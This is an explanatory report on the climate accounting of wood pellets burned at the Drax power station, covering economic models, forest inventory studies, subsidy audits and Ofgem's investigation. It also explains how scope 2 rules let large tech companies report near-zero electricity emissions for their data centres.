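Buchholz and colleagues assumed the same plantation area in both scenarios. Economists object that a new buyer raises the value of growing trees, and that owners respond. *Why modeling forests requires integrated biological and economic modeling* (Sohngen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument using the Global Timber Model, a simulation of the world's wood markets that Brent Sohngen of Ohio State University and others have developed since the 1990s.

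Owners in the model look decades ahead. If they expect demand to keep growing, they may leave trees standing longer to sell more wood later, switch to faster-growing varieties, fertilise, or plant new land. They may also cut old forest that was previously too remote to be worth harvesting. This releases carbon, but it supplies little of the wood in the model. Sohngen and colleagues cite the world's planted forests as evidence that real owners plan ahead. These forests cover 293 million hectares and have expanded by about 4 million hectares a year since 1990.

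Their best-known result comes from a 2020 paper by Favero, Daigneault and Sohngen. In a scenario where the world cuts emissions drastically and burns a lot of wood to do so, the annual return on American forest land rises 415% above the baseline by 2100. American forest area grows by 88%, and global forest area grows by a billion hectares, or 31%. Drax's purchases could not move prices nearly that much, so the scenario is a poor guide to the effects of the present pellet trade. Sohngen and colleagues also acknowledge that higher demand in their model always increases investment in forests but does not always increase forest carbon.

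Annette Cowie and co-authors took a similar position in 2021, arguing that studies of managed landscapes should include how owners respond to markets.

### How much forest does a higher price create?

In 2023 Peng, Searchinger and colleagues estimated in the journal *Nature* that wood harvests would emit 3.5 to 4.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year over the coming decades, compared with leaving the forests alone. Sohngen's group sent *Nature* a critique. Before it appeared, Searchinger and Berry, in *What Economics Does — or Doesn’t — Tell Us About the Climate Consequences*, turned the argument on the Global Timber Model itself. (Steven Berry is an economist at Yale, and the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, published the article in 2024.)

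Searchinger and Berry concentrated on the modellers' assumption that forest area grows by 30% if the return on forest land doubles. The modellers had cited a study of American land use by the economist Ruben Lubowski, which Searchinger and Berry say was misread. Lubowski found that doubling the return on forestry would raise the small share of American farmland that turns into forest in any five-year period by 30%, so if 1% of the land would have switched, 1.3% would switch instead. Lubowski's own figure for the growth in total forest area was 0.4%, one seventy-fifth of the modellers' figure.

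Sohngen and colleagues replied that 0.4% is a short-run response, whereas their model concerns owners who expect higher returns for decades. They cited another of Lubowski's results, in which a subsidy of $100 an acre expanded American forest by 86%. Assuming that the subsidy was annual and the original return was $17 an acre, they calculated that forest area grows by nearly 20% for each doubling of returns. (Adding $100 to $17 is a rise of 588%, not the 488% they used, and correcting this would bring the response closer to 15%.) They also cited work by Sohngen and Brown on three southern states. Searchinger, Berry and Peng answered in *Illustration How the Global Timber Model Misinterpreted the Elasticity of Forest Area* that Lubowski's method still gave only a small response when extended to a full century.

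| Basis of the estimate | Extra forest if returns double |
|---|---|
| Lubowski, five years, as Searchinger and Berry read it | 0.4% |
| Lubowski, extended to 100 years, as Searchinger and colleagues read it | 2.5% |
| Lubowski's subsidy result, as Sohngen and colleagues read it | nearly 20% |
| Global Timber Model | 30% |
| Sohngen and Brown, three southern states | 46% |

Even the higher figures would not convert directly into stored carbon, because if farmers plant trees on cropland, someone may clear forest elsewhere to grow the lost food. Some versions of the Global Timber Model constrain forest expansion for this reason, but Searchinger and Berry found no evidence for the value chosen for that constraint.

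*Nature* finally published the critique on 30 October 2025, together with Searchinger, Berry and Peng's *Reply to: Carbon implications of wood harvesting and forest management*. By then the two sides were also arguing about whether to credit the carbon that trees take up before they are harvested. In *Comments on the Searchinger, Berry and Peng response* (2025), Sohngen maintains that people who plant and tend forests should get that credit, whereas Searchinger's group counts only the regrowth after the harvest. Searchinger and Berry argue that wood may be better than some alternative use of the land and still cause emissions. In their comparison, a driver who switches from a large American car to a small one cuts carbon dioxide emissions from about 6.2 tonnes a year to 3.1, but the small car still emits those 3.1 tonnes.

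Sohngen's comparison between more and less demand is closer to the right test of additionality than a comparison with no harvesting, because many owners would have cut their trees for timber anyway. But crediting pellets with all the growth before a harvest overstates their effect. A pine that reached age 15 in 2021 was a seedling in about 2006, three years before the EU adopted the renewable energy law that set off the export trade, so its owner was planting for sawmills and pulp mills.

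Newer work on the American South supports part of each side's argument. *Forest carbon under increasing product demand and land use change* (Henderson, Abt and Abt, 2024) combines a regional timber market model with statistical estimates of how land use responds to income, population and the return on pine. Higher returns led owners to plant more pine, but scenarios with more pulpwood demand from pellet mills still ended with less carbon in the forest. The scenario that held the most carbon combined high demand for sawlogs with low demand for pulpwood, although the ranking could change with the length of the projection because timber prices and planting move in long cycles.

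The US Forest Service's *Sawtimber demand promotes forest carbon gains* (2025), a summary of research from its southern station, reports that new pine plantations replace some natural pine forest as well as farmland. A large increase in planting in response to demand can therefore add much less forest than it seems to. The summary concludes that demand for most wood products tends to raise forest carbon over time, except demand for pulpwood used to make paper or pellets.

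This is a problem for anyone defending pellets on economic grounds, because it comes from researchers who accept that owners respond to prices. Owners have also had less price incentive to plant. *Forest Carbon 201*, a guide from the American economics institute Resources for the Future, attributes the stabilising of forest area between 1982 and 2002 to rising returns, but notes that less land has moved into or out of forest since timber prices levelled off. A Biomass Research and Development Board (2019) presentation on southern forest markets did describe pellet demand as large enough to affect the price of pine pulpwood. It suggested that forest carbon could rise as a result, but warned that timing matters.

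### Measuring the forest around the mills

Between 2000 and 2019, pellet production capacity in seven south-eastern coastal states grew from about 41,000 tonnes a year to 6.7 million. If pellet demand reduces the carbon stored in forests, the effect of such fast growth should be detectable in the national forest inventory, for which government crews measure the same plots every few years.

Aguilar, Mirzaee and colleagues (2020), in *Expansion of US wood pellet industry points to positive trends*, drew circles around 123 places in the eastern United States where a pellet mill had operated between 2005 and 2017. The radius was 80 kilometres for large mills and 48 for small ones, about as far as mills usually truck wood. They used data from 38,626 plots to estimate the state of the forest in each circle every three years. They compared the coastal southeast, which exports pellets to Europe,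 with the rest of the East, where mills sell to American customers.

The operation of large mills was associated with more carbon in live trees but fewer standing dead trees. In the coastal southeast, each additional year of operation was associated with fewer live trees and less soil carbon than in the rest of the East. Aguilar and colleagues thought this probably reflected more intensive forestry, but warned that the comparison could not prove cause. Forests in Georgia and New England differ for many reasons besides the pellet trade.

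Aguilar, Sudekum and colleagues (2022), in *Impacts of the US southeast wood pellet industry on local forest carbon*, made a closer comparison. They started with 39,882 plots in the seven states and paired each plot inside a mill's buying circle with one outside that had been about equally likely to attract a mill. They judged that likelihood by forest type, ownership, roads, and the distance to ports, pulp mills and wood-burning power stations. They then compared how carbon changed over time in the two groups. This method, *difference-in-differences*, removes the effects of any fixed difference between the groups and any trend they share.

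Live trees near the mills gained carbon relative to the matched plots, while dead trees and soils showed no net effect. The researchers found some temporary loss of soil carbon, and mixed results where mills were large or their circles overlapped. They concluded that the industry had met the condition of "forest carbon neutrality" in that region and period. The study is the best evidence against the Buchholz result because it compares the forest with an estimate of what would otherwise have happened, rather than only with its own past. If it is right, counting emissions from the burnt wood as zero was correct for those forests in those years.

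Biofuels Digest's *New peer-reviewed study shows wood pellet industry met forest carbon neutrality* reported the industry's welcome for the paper. The paper was published in *Scientific Reports*, but the industry misidentified the journal as *Nature*, which has the same publisher.

The finding may partly reflect the age of the trees, which is not among the listed matching variables. Young pine gains carbon quickly, so carbon will rise for a while around a mill built where young plantations are plentiful, whatever the mill buys. The researchers checked whether the two groups had followed similar trends before the mills arrived, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. Pellet mills could also affect the comparison plots by raising the price of wood across a state. Owners outside the circles would then cut or plant more too, and the comparison would miss the change. Buchholz and Pritchard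 object that the study groups all private timberland together, although mills buy mainly from particular kinds of owner. The study also leaves out Louisiana, where all three of the Drax mills buy wood.

The effect that Buchholz and colleagues predict would be hard to isolate even with a perfect inventory, because it is small compared with the variation in live-tree carbon. The 38 tonnes of fresh wood they give for a thinned hectare contain roughly 9.5 tonnes of carbon. If thinning supplied all the forest wood for the three mills, owners would thin about 11% of the surrounding small-owner plantations in the five years between typical inventory visits. This would lower the average across those plantations by about 1 tonne of carbon per hectare. Live trees in the 2022 study's sample held an average of 67 tonnes per hectare, with a standard deviation of 48.5.

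Averaging over thousands of plots can reveal a difference of 1 tonne, but a difference that small between land near pellet mills and land elsewhere could also have other causes. These include pulp mill closures, changes in house building, storms, and extra carbon dioxide in the air, which makes trees grow faster. Sohngen and colleagues cite an estimate that the extra carbon dioxide added 21 cubic metres of wood per hectare to natural loblolly pine between 1970 and 2015, and 35 to planted loblolly. Forest near a pellet mill may therefore gain carbon faster simply because more of it is planted pine.

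For the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study confirms harmful impacts of biomass industry*, researchers at Clark University used satellite images to assess how much forest cover had disappeared near pellet mills. These images can show that trees have gone, but not whether the owner cut them for a pellet mill, a sawmill or a housing estate. A thinning is also harder to see than a clear-cut, because most of the trees may remain.

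The same difficulty limits claims that pellets create forest. Enviva, a large American pellet producer, reported in a briefing note that planted forest in the southeast had shrunk slightly between two inventories, from 47.5 to 46.9 million acres, while forest biomass rose by 12% between 2009 and 2017. Enviva was responding to the charge that pellets turn natural forest into plantations, but its figures also show no increase in planted area. Dovetail Partners' *Review and Comments Related to the Chatham House Report* (2017), which Drax supported, attributed the lack of visible growth in timberland to a pellet market that was too small and too recent to affect the statistics. If so, those statistics cannot rule out harm from pellets either.

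According to Buchholz and Pritchard, the British government accepted in a December 2025 consultation that a change in management can leave a forest with less carbon than it would otherwise have had, even if the total is stable. The government added that it had not seen robust evidence of such a long-term effect. For the reasons above, monitoring alone is unlikely to provide that evidence.

### What remains in dispute

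Dovetail Partners and the Chatham House report it attacks both favour sawmill residues that have no lasting use, as do Buchholz and colleagues, who add wood that loggers would otherwise burn in piles. *Can You Fight Climate Change by Burning Wood?*, in which Buchholz's firm, the Spatial Informatics Group, describes the 2021 study, also supports new fuel plantations, provided they do not replace carbon-rich vegetation. Sohngen and colleagues think cutting old-growth forest probably always causes net emissions, and Searchinger and Berry agree that fast-growing plantations can spare natural forests from logging. Nobody disputes that forests in the American South are gaining carbon overall, but the two sides disagree about whether they would have gained more without the pellet mills. The same argument continues in work on power stations with carbon capture, such as Searchinger, Peng and colleagues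 (2026), *Decades of increased emissions from forest-fuelled BECCS*.

For southern pine logs, the answer depends mostly on how strongly owners respond to price. Suppose again that the three Drax mills cause 64,000 hectares of extra thinning a year, and that each thinned hectare holds 9.5 tonnes less carbon until the clear-cut ten years later. At any time, the forest then holds about 6 million tonnes less carbon. About 91,000 hectares of new forest, equal to 3% of the existing small-owner plantations, would make up the difference if it held 67 tonnes of carbon per hectare, which is generous for young pine. With the Global Timber Model's response, owners would plant that much if the return on forest land rose by about 11%. With Lubowski's five-year response, as Searchinger and Berry read it, the return would have to rise by about 800%. A growing pellet market might cause an 11% rise, but not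 an 800% one.

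## What do the auditors of wood pellets check?

Auditors of wood pellets check whether a power station's fuel meets the sustainability rules attached to British subsidies. They do not try to work out how landowners respond to prices. The National Audit Office's *The government’s support for biomass* (2024), a review by Parliament's spending watchdog, put government support for biomass heat and power at £22 billion between 2002 and 2023, including £6.5 billion for the Drax power station. Much of Drax's share comes through the Renewables Obligation, which gives the station certificates that electricity suppliers need and ends for Drax in 2027.

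The station's subsidy depends on meeting the sustainability rules, but the rules don't affect whether it can count emissions from burning pellets as zero. The UK government's *Common biomass sustainability framework* (2025), a consultation document that also describes the current checks, lists no sustainability criteria for solid biomass under Britain's emissions trading scheme. A shipload that failed the checks could therefore lose its subsidy and still be counted as zero emissions.

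### One shipload, from the forest to the subsidy

Suppose a ship carries pellets from Drax's Amite mill to Yorkshire. One fifth of the wood was sawmill residues and four fifths was small pine logs, the mixture Buchholz and colleagues assumed for that mill.

Drax first needs evidence about the forest. It can use a certificate from a government-approved scheme, submit its own evidence, or combine the two. The documents include aerial photographs, chain-of-custody records that track the wood from one owner to the next, and regional risk assessments. A regional assessment suits a mill like Amite, which buys from many small owners. The assessment has to show that the risk of wood breaking the rules is low across the whole supply area. If the evidence does not support that, the supplier must reduce the risk or redraw the area. Reviewers of the assessment see evidence about the region and have to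 trust that each plantation resembles the rest.

Only 70% of the wood Drax burns each month has to come from a sustainable source. Drax burned about 625,000 tonnes a month in 2025, so the rule would allow up to 187,500 tonnes a month without evidence of a sustainable source.

Drax also has to report what kind of wood went into the pellets. Sawdust and logs are hard to tell apart once the mill has ground and pressed them, so everyone further along the chain relies on records made at the mill or earlier. Some categories also depend on local custom. A sawlog is a log good enough to saw into timber, and an operator may define it by the specification of the sawmill nearest to where the tree grew. The same log can therefore be a sawlog in one district and low-grade roundwood in another. The Renewables Obligation requires stations to report sawlogs but does not restrict their use.

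Many British users certify their wood through the Sustainable Biomass Program (SBP), a voluntary scheme. SBP writes a standard and approves certification bodies, firms that audit pellet producers and other companies in the supply chain against it. Their auditors visit sites to check that internal audits, paperwork and systems are adequate. If they have concerns, they can visit again or recommend that SBP suspend the certificate. Buyers trust that the producer's systems also worked between visits. The government compares SBP's standard with its own rules before accepting the certificates, but has no fixed schedule for repeating the comparison.

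Drax adds up the emissions from producing and delivering the pellets (S in the earlier formula) and submits the total to show that it is below the supply-chain emissions limit. It can use SBP certification as proof. The calculation also counts carbon lost when land changes use, for example when forest becomes cropland. A pine plantation that owners thin or replant is still a forest, so the calculation leaves out the carbon it loses to thinning. The calculation can therefore reveal a wasteful dryer or a long lorry journey, but not extra cutting.

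Once a year, the station hires an independent auditor to check the volume of wood, the type of fuel, and whether the station complied with the forest and emissions criteria. The auditor considers whether the station's systems are likely to produce reasonably accurate information, what controls the station has against fraud and error, and how it sampled its data. The scheme requires only limited assurance, for which auditors generally work from a desk. The UK government acknowledges that relying on certificates makes the scheme depend heavily on the certifiers' own work.

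The energy regulator, Ofgem, receives the monthly submissions and the annual audit report, and issues the certificates. It can investigate a station and withhold support. But the government relies on submitted evidence and other people's audits to oversee the supply chain, and officials do not inspect forests or mills. Ofgem can demand data from Drax but not from SBP or the certification bodies.

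### What the forest carbon test asks

Under the current rules, auditors check whether the forest's productivity is maintained. Operators need an inventory good enough to show that loggers take wood no faster than the area can supply it in the long term. The government treats this as a proxy for the forest's carbon stock, reasoning that the stock should stay about level if growth at least balances removals.

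SBP's standard addresses carbon directly. It allows wood from an area where the carbon stock is stable or increasing. It also allows wood from an area where the stock is falling, provided that the decline has natural causes, such as fire or pests, and the purchase either recovers material that would otherwise be lost or helps the forest regenerate. The phrase "would otherwise be lost" refers to a counterfactual, but it applies only to this exception.

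A forest can pass both tests while pellet demand reduces the carbon it holds. Suppose that trees in a supply area grow by 100 tonnes of carbon a year and loggers remove 60. The stock rises by 40 tonnes a year. A pellet mill opens, and removals rise to 80 tonnes. The stock still rises, now by 20 tonnes a year, and growth is still 1.25 times the harvest. After ten years, the forest holds 200 tonnes more than when the mill opened and 200 tonnes less than it would have held without the mill. (The example ignores any change in growth caused by the cutting.)

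The UK government's *Consultation on the Common Biomass Sustainability Framework* (2025) accepts in its technical annex that a larger harvest can create a carbon debt even where growth exceeds cutting, and that keeping the ratio of growth to harvest above 1 would not prevent this.

The ratio can also make harmless cutting look harmful. The annex models 100 hectares of Sitka spruce, which owners clear-cut at 50 years and replant. Growth and harvest match every year if the stands are evenly spread across all ages. But if many of the trees were planted at about the same time, they mature together and the harvest exceeds growth for a period, although nobody has changed how they manage the forest. British woodland replanted after the wars has this pattern, and so do parts of the American South where trees spread over abandoned farmland. A strict annual rule would stop purchases during those periods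 but allow them in the pellet mill example above.

The annex lists three changes in management that could lower the long-term stock: cutting trees younger, taking more wood (for example by thinning stands that owners previously left alone), and removing slow-rotting residues. Buchholz and colleagues predicted extra thinning around the Drax mills. The officials are less sure that thinning does harm, because it can produce better timber, which stores carbon in buildings, and can protect the remaining trees from drought and fire. They think residue removal would be too difficult to verify.

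Officials considered ways to detect such changes, including tracking the average age of harvested trees and the time between clear-cuts. A fall in either could reveal more intensive cutting, but would not show that pellet demand caused it. To measure the effect, analysts would need to know what would have happened without the change, which the annex calls "unverifiable". The annex also rejects a baseline in which nobody harvests the forest, because most pellet wood comes from forests that already supply timber. This leaves open how much owners would have cut there without pellet mills.

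The government decided that a rule on management changes might be disproportionate, given the lack of robust evidence. But the annex also reports that national forest statistics do not routinely record trees' age at harvest, and that modelled carbon losses could be substantial if the changes happened. Because the relevant data are missing, the lack of evidence is a weak reason for confidence. The consultation did ask what data the government could collect.

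### Ofgem's investigation of Drax

On 31 May 2023, Ofgem opened an investigation into Drax's "profiling" data, an annual return on the characteristics of its wood, including the type of forest it came from and the share of sawlogs. A BBC documentary had examined Drax's sourcing. Ofgem reviewed more than 3,000 documents and interviewed staff at several levels of the company.

Ofgem closed the case in August 2024. It found that Drax had lacked adequate controls over its data and had misreported its profiling data for the year to March 2022. Drax also could not supply enough evidence to show how it had arrived at the figures, or that its data on forest type and sawlogs for Canadian shipments were reliable. These failures amounted to two breaches of its obligations. Drax accepted the findings, agreed to report the figures again and paid £25 million into a redress fund, about 5% of the £548 million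 that Ofgem estimated its certificates were worth in 2023–24.

Ofgem did not find that Drax had misreported deliberately, received certificates wrongly or fallen below the 70% threshold. City AM's *Drax* reports that the company's chief executive, Will Gardiner, welcomed those conclusions and said the company was investing to improve confidence in its reporting.

The errors were in profiling data, which the government collects to monitor the use of primary forest and sawlogs. Ofgem does not use this data to issue certificates, so the errors are very unlikely to have affected the subsidy. If Drax had reported twice as many Canadian sawlogs and still met the forest criteria, it would have received the same money. An independent auditor had given assurance on the forest and emissions criteria for that year, and Ofgem's decision does not contradict that opinion.

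Critics also asked about reports on Drax's Canadian supply chain that the company had commissioned from the accountants KPMG. Ofgem read them during the investigation and found no evidence that Drax had broken its sustainability obligations. Drax considers the reports legally privileged. It let officials from the energy department see them in February 2025, but the public cannot check Ofgem's reading. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates listed companies' disclosures, separately investigated Drax's past statements about its wood. According to Drax's *Closure of Investigation by the FCA*, the regulator ended that investigation in June 2026 without taking action.

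The settlement also required a more demanding audit than the annual one. The accountants Forvis Mazars began it in September 2025, to reasonable assurance. It covers 98% of Drax's supply chain for 2023–24, but checks only forest type and sawlog content. Drax ran the tender and pays for the work, and Ofgem takes part through a three-way agreement. Ofgem's *Progress update on independent audit of Drax* reports that the first phase, on Canadian wood, found the data materially correct but the documentation of reviews and assumptions in need of improvement. Ofgem will publish a summary, but not the full report, when the auditors have finished the remaining countries.

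### Doubts about the checks themselves

Before that settlement, the National Audit Office had concluded that the government could not show that it was adequately checking generators' compliance. This is a criticism of the evidence for the system and does not mean that the wood broke the rules. Drax and the REA, a renewable energy trade association, welcomed the review in Canadian Biomass' *Drax, U.K. REA welcome NAO report on government support for biomass* (2024), emphasising its comments on the role of sustainably sourced biomass in reaching net zero.

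In *Government's support for biomass* (2025), the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise public spending, criticised the reliance on self-reporting and outside certifiers. The committee said this gave "a sense that generators are marking their own homework", according to *Drax needs a better policeman*, a newspaper column archived by News Sniffer. It added that neither the energy department nor Ofgem knew whether the approach to assurance was effective. The REA called the findings deeply disappointing and said it would write to the committee to correct factual inaccuracies.

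In the consultation, the government describes the evidence it gathered as robust and says it has no reason to doubt the certifiers' work. But it also reports that neither it nor Ofgem has an overarching way to check that the certifiers' auditors are properly qualified or follow the assurance standard. Financial auditors in Britain must hand over to another firm after ten years, but the standard for sustainability audits does not require rotation.

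The consultation proposes a ten-year limit for these auditors too. They would have to declare conflicts of interest, and each certification scheme would be compared with the rules again at least every five years. A risk assessment would determine whether a station needs limited or reasonable assurance. The government also asked for views on official site visits and on powers to demand data from certifiers, but said it did not intend to introduce either at this stage. These proposals would make the audit findings more reliable, but would not change what auditors check about forest carbon.

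### The rules after 2027, and the EU's version

Drax's next contract, which runs from April 2027 to 2031, has stricter sourcing terms as well as the fixed price and capped output described earlier. All of the wood must meet the sustainability criteria, and the supply-chain emissions limit follows an earlier version of the EU's renewable energy directive. Drax (2026) confirmed in its annual results that it had signed the contract. The energy minister Michael Shanks said in a parliamentary answer that the contract also strengthens monitoring and verification (Parallel Parliament, *Biofuels*, 2025).

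The proposed common framework would apply to heat and transport fuels as well as electricity. The consultation closed on 27 February 2026. Ember argued in its response, *Common biomass sustainability framework* (2026), that the proposals did not do enough to address the high emissions, cost and import dependence of biomass power. On 28 April, Shanks told Parliament that the government was still developing the framework, according to Parallel Parliament's *Biofuels* (2026).

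| Rule | Renewables Obligation | UK proposal, December 2025 | EU's current directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wood that must meet the forest criteria | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Forest carbon | Productivity maintained | Productivity maintained, and long-term carbon stock stable or rising | Productivity maintained; carbon stock monitored or maintained, depending on the country |
| Sawlogs | Reported but allowed | Barred, perhaps with a small tolerance | Barred |
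| Primary forest | No direct ban | Barred, except after storms or to control fire, pests or disease | Barred |
| Sawmill residues | Must meet the forest criteria | Must meet them, with possible exemptions | Exempt |

None of these sets of rules requires auditors to check whether the forest holds less carbon than it would have held without the purchase. The audit results matter more in the EU, however. According to Booth (2026), in *What the European Commission isn’t telling you about bioenergy*, wood counts as zero-emission in the EU's emissions trading scheme only if it meets the directive's sustainability criteria. A power station whose wood fails a check there should therefore lose its zero rating as well as any subsidy.

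Booth's open letter also quotes the European Commission's reply to a formal challenge, in which the Commission wrote that the directive's two main forest provisions "do not address significant climate change mitigation on their own". Booth campaigns against wood burning and chose the quotations, but the Commission's stated reason for counting emissions from burning wood as zero is to avoid double counting, which is also the reason for the inventory rule. Meeting the criteria allows the emissions to be counted as zero, but it doesn't show that the wood has no net effect on the atmosphere.

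### What a category stands in for

Forvis Mazars' work on Canadian wood suggests that an auditor with enough time and access can check whether wood belongs to a category such as "sawlog", and the same should be true of "residue" or "thinning". Each category matters for the climate because of an assumption about what would otherwise have happened to the wood, but the auditor does not check that assumption.

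Sawmill residues are an example. The UK government justifies lighter rules for them on the grounds that they often have no other use, and that mills historically burned what better-paying buyers didn't want or left it to rot. This may be true of most sawdust, but it is wrong for a load that would otherwise have gone into particle board, and an auditor would correctly classify both as sawmill residues. The EU goes further by exempting sawdust from forest criteria that the same wood would have had to meet as a log.

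For the Amite shipload, the logs matter more. The invented figures used earlier give a range of effects for wood that holds as much carbon as 1 tonne of carbon dioxide. If loggers would otherwise have burned the logs in piles, and the sawmill would have burned its residues, the pellets save 0.4 tonnes from the day they are burned. If the logs came from trees that would otherwise have stayed standing, the pellets add 0.4 tonnes on that day and take 30 years to reach parity. The certificate, the emissions calculation and the auditor's opinion could be the same in both cases.

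## How does a data centre's electricity become zero emissions in a company's accounts?

Unlike a shipload of pellets, which an auditor can trace to a mill, a data centre's electricity can't be traced to one power station, because every generator on a grid feeds the same wires. Companies therefore need a rule for assigning emissions to the electricity they buy. The GHG Protocol has provided two since 2015. Its guidance requires companies to report a location-based figure and, where contracts or certificates exist, a market-based one, according to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026).

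For one grid and one year, the calculations are:

Location-based emissions = E × A

Market-based emissions = C × F + (E − C) × R

E is the electricity the company uses, in megawatt-hours, and A is the grid's average emission rate, in tonnes per megawatt-hour. C is the part of E that the company covers with certificates or contracts, and F is the emission rate of the plants they come from. R is the emission rate for the rest of E. A company that uses several grids repeats the calculation for each and adds the results. F is zero for wind and solar power, so if the company covers all its electricity with them (C = E), its market-based figure is zero whatever the local power stations burn.

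### Certificates, contracts and the electricity left over

A renewable generator can sell certificates with its electricity or separately, and traders call those sold separately "unbundled". The company that claims a megawatt-hour must retire its certificate so that nobody else can use it. A power purchase agreement lowers the market-based figure only if the buyer also gets the certificates. In a "virtual" agreement, the developer sells its power into its local market, and the two parties settle the difference between the market price and an agreed price. The buyer's data centre can be on a different grid.

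Under the 2015 guidance, companies should use certificates from the same market as their electricity consumption, dated as close to it as possible. The GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* explains that, in practice, companies use certificates from the same year and from anywhere in a market as wide as the EU, or the United States and Canada together. A company can therefore use certificates from a Texan solar farm's output in June to cover electricity it uses in Virginia on a December night.

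The accounts add up only if the rate R is the *residual mix*, the emission rate of the electricity that nobody has claimed. Suppose a grid produces 500 megawatt-hours from wind and 500 from fossil fuel, which emits 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Total emissions are 400 tonnes, and the average rate is 0.4. Two customers use 500 megawatt-hours each. The first buys all the wind certificates and reports zero. The second buys none. If it uses the residual mix, which is 0.8, it reports 400 tonnes and the total is right. If it uses the grid average instead, it reports 200 tonnes, and half of the emissions are missing from the accounts because both customers have counted the same wind power.

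The current guidance allows the grid average where no residual mix exists, which is most of the world. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Alphabet, Google's parent company, includes Alphabet's note that comprehensive residual mixes exist only for Europe and that their absence elsewhere may cause double counting. According to Ernst & Young's report of the same title on Amazon, that company uses a partial residual mix for the United States, which removes only the sales certified by one scheme, Green-e. A data-centre operator with certificates for all its electricity is unaffected because E − C is zero, so the undercounted emissions are in the accounts of other customers on the grid.

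### What the four largest companies report

The scope 2 figures below come from those two reviews, from Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) and from Meta's *Independent Accountants Review Report* (2025). They cover whole companies, including offices and Amazon's warehouses, not AI alone.

| Company | Period | Location-based (million tonnes) | Market-based (million tonnes) | Market-based as a share of location-based |
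|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2025 | 21.82 | 3.74 | 17% |
| Google | 2025 | 15.15 | 2.82 | 19% |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 12.03 | 2.71 | 23% |
| Meta | 2024 | 5.97 | 0.001 | 0.02% |

Google reports 2.8 million tonnes of emissions, although it also reports procuring 100% of its electricity from renewable sources. It calculates that percentage by dividing renewable megawatt-hours worldwide, including the renewable share of local grids, by its worldwide consumption. A surplus on one continent can therefore make up for a shortage on another. The emissions calculation is stricter. The Asia Pacific region accounts for only 15% of Google's location-based emissions but two thirds of its market-based emissions, whereas in North America contracts and certificates reduce 11.7 million tonnes to 0.8 million. Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* says that operational emissions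 (scope 1 plus market-based scope 2) fell by 2% in 2025 while electricity demand grew.

Microsoft's market-based figure rose more than tenfold in a year, from 259,090 tonnes, while its location-based figure rose by 21%. Its accounts for earlier years had used "spot" certificates, which are unbundled and bought under short-term agreements, but the company stopped using them in February 2025. If the market-based figure had stayed at the same share of the location-based one, it would have been about 313,000 tonnes. The actual figure was 2.4 million tonnes higher, and most of that difference therefore reflects a change in what Microsoft bought rather than extra fuel burned at power stations. ESG Today's *Microsoft’s Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals* quotes Microsoft describing what it gave up as "non-additional, unbundled renewable energy certificates". Scope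 2 now makes up 13% of the company's total emissions, up from nearly 2%, according to Microsoft's *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026).

The published quantities do not quite explain the new figure. Microsoft used 37.0 million megawatt-hours of electricity and matched 34.5 million with renewable purchases, leaving 2.5 million unmatched. Dividing the market-based emissions by that remainder gives 1.09 tonnes per megawatt-hour, more than most coal-fired power stations emit. Microsoft's total for matched electricity can include purchases made for its own renewable targets, so some of those purchases probably did not lower the scope 2 figure.

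Amazon's location-based figure is almost six times its market-based one and appears only in a footnote to the schedule that Ernst & Young reviewed. Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge* reports that the company's emissions from purchased electricity rose by 34% in 2025, partly because of its data centres.

### Meta reconsiders 2030

Meta's figure of 1,358 tonnes is the closest of the four to zero, yet Meta is the first of these companies to say publicly that it may move its climate deadline. Its 2026 sustainability report, published on 19 November, puts its total net emissions for 2025 at 11.9 million tonnes, up 45% in a year. With location-based figures for electricity, the total is 21.7 million. Clancy (2026) explains in *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* that both totals cover all scopes, including suppliers. Emissions from capital goods rose by 58% and those from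 purchased goods and services by 36%, mainly because Meta is building data centres so fast. Electricity certificates cannot cancel these emissions, which include those from making concrete and chips.

Meta matches 100% of its electricity use with renewable energy, yet its electricity footprint grew by almost 38% in 2025, in line with a 35% rise in consumption. If the 38% refers to location-based emissions, they reached about 8.2 million tonnes.

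In 2020 Meta promised net-zero emissions across its whole value chain by 2030. Two executives, Rachel Peterson and Blair Swedeen, now write that the company is "re-evaluating our timelines, sequencing and interim milestones", including the 2030 date. They blame faster AI growth than they had planned for, long waits for permits and grid connections, and slow progress in supplying low-carbon building materials. They gave no date for a decision. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are keeping their targets, although their latest reports show total emissions up by 18%, 16% and 25% respectively.

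Harder (2026), in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*, reports that Meta has contracted more than 30 gigawatts of clean energy, less than half of which is generating. The utility Entergy is pursuing seven gas-fired units in Louisiana, totalling more than 5,200 megawatts, to serve Meta's data centres. If Meta buys that electricity and retires solar certificates for the same number of megawatt-hours, the present rules let it report zero emissions from the electricity. If Meta ran a gas plant itself, the plant's emissions would fall under scope 1, where electricity certificates do not count. The reported figure can therefore depend on who operates the plant, even if the emissions are identical.

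The gap between the two ways of counting is likely to widen. *Hyperscaler emissions expected to jump 60 percent in 2026* (Giles, 2026) reports a forecast by the start-up Bricola Group that Alphabet, Amazon's cloud business, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together emit 215 million tonnes in 2026, or 140 million after deducting certificates and similar instruments. Bricola extrapolated from the companies' capital spending, so its figures are a rough guide to the size of the deductions.

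### One data centre, counted by the year and by the hour

Suppose a data centre draws a steady 100 megawatts. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, it uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. The local grid emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so the data centre's location-based emissions are 350,400 tonnes. The operator buys 876,000 certificates from a solar farm, one for each megawatt-hour, and reports market-based emissions of zero.

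The solar farm produces 300 megawatts for eight hours a day and nothing for the other sixteen, though real output varies with the season and the weather. Over a year that comes to 876,000 megawatt-hours, as much as the data centre uses. But the data centre can use only 100 of the 300 megawatts during the sunny hours, and the rest of the time it runs on other grid power. Only 292,000 megawatt-hours, a third of its consumption, coincide with solar generation. At the grid's average emissions rate, the remaining 584,000 cause 233,600 tonnes of emissions.

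| Method | Megawatt-hours covered | Emissions reported (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | Not applicable | 350,400 |
| Market-based, matched by year | 876,000 | 0 |
| Market-based, matched by hour, remainder at the grid average | 292,000 | 233,600 |
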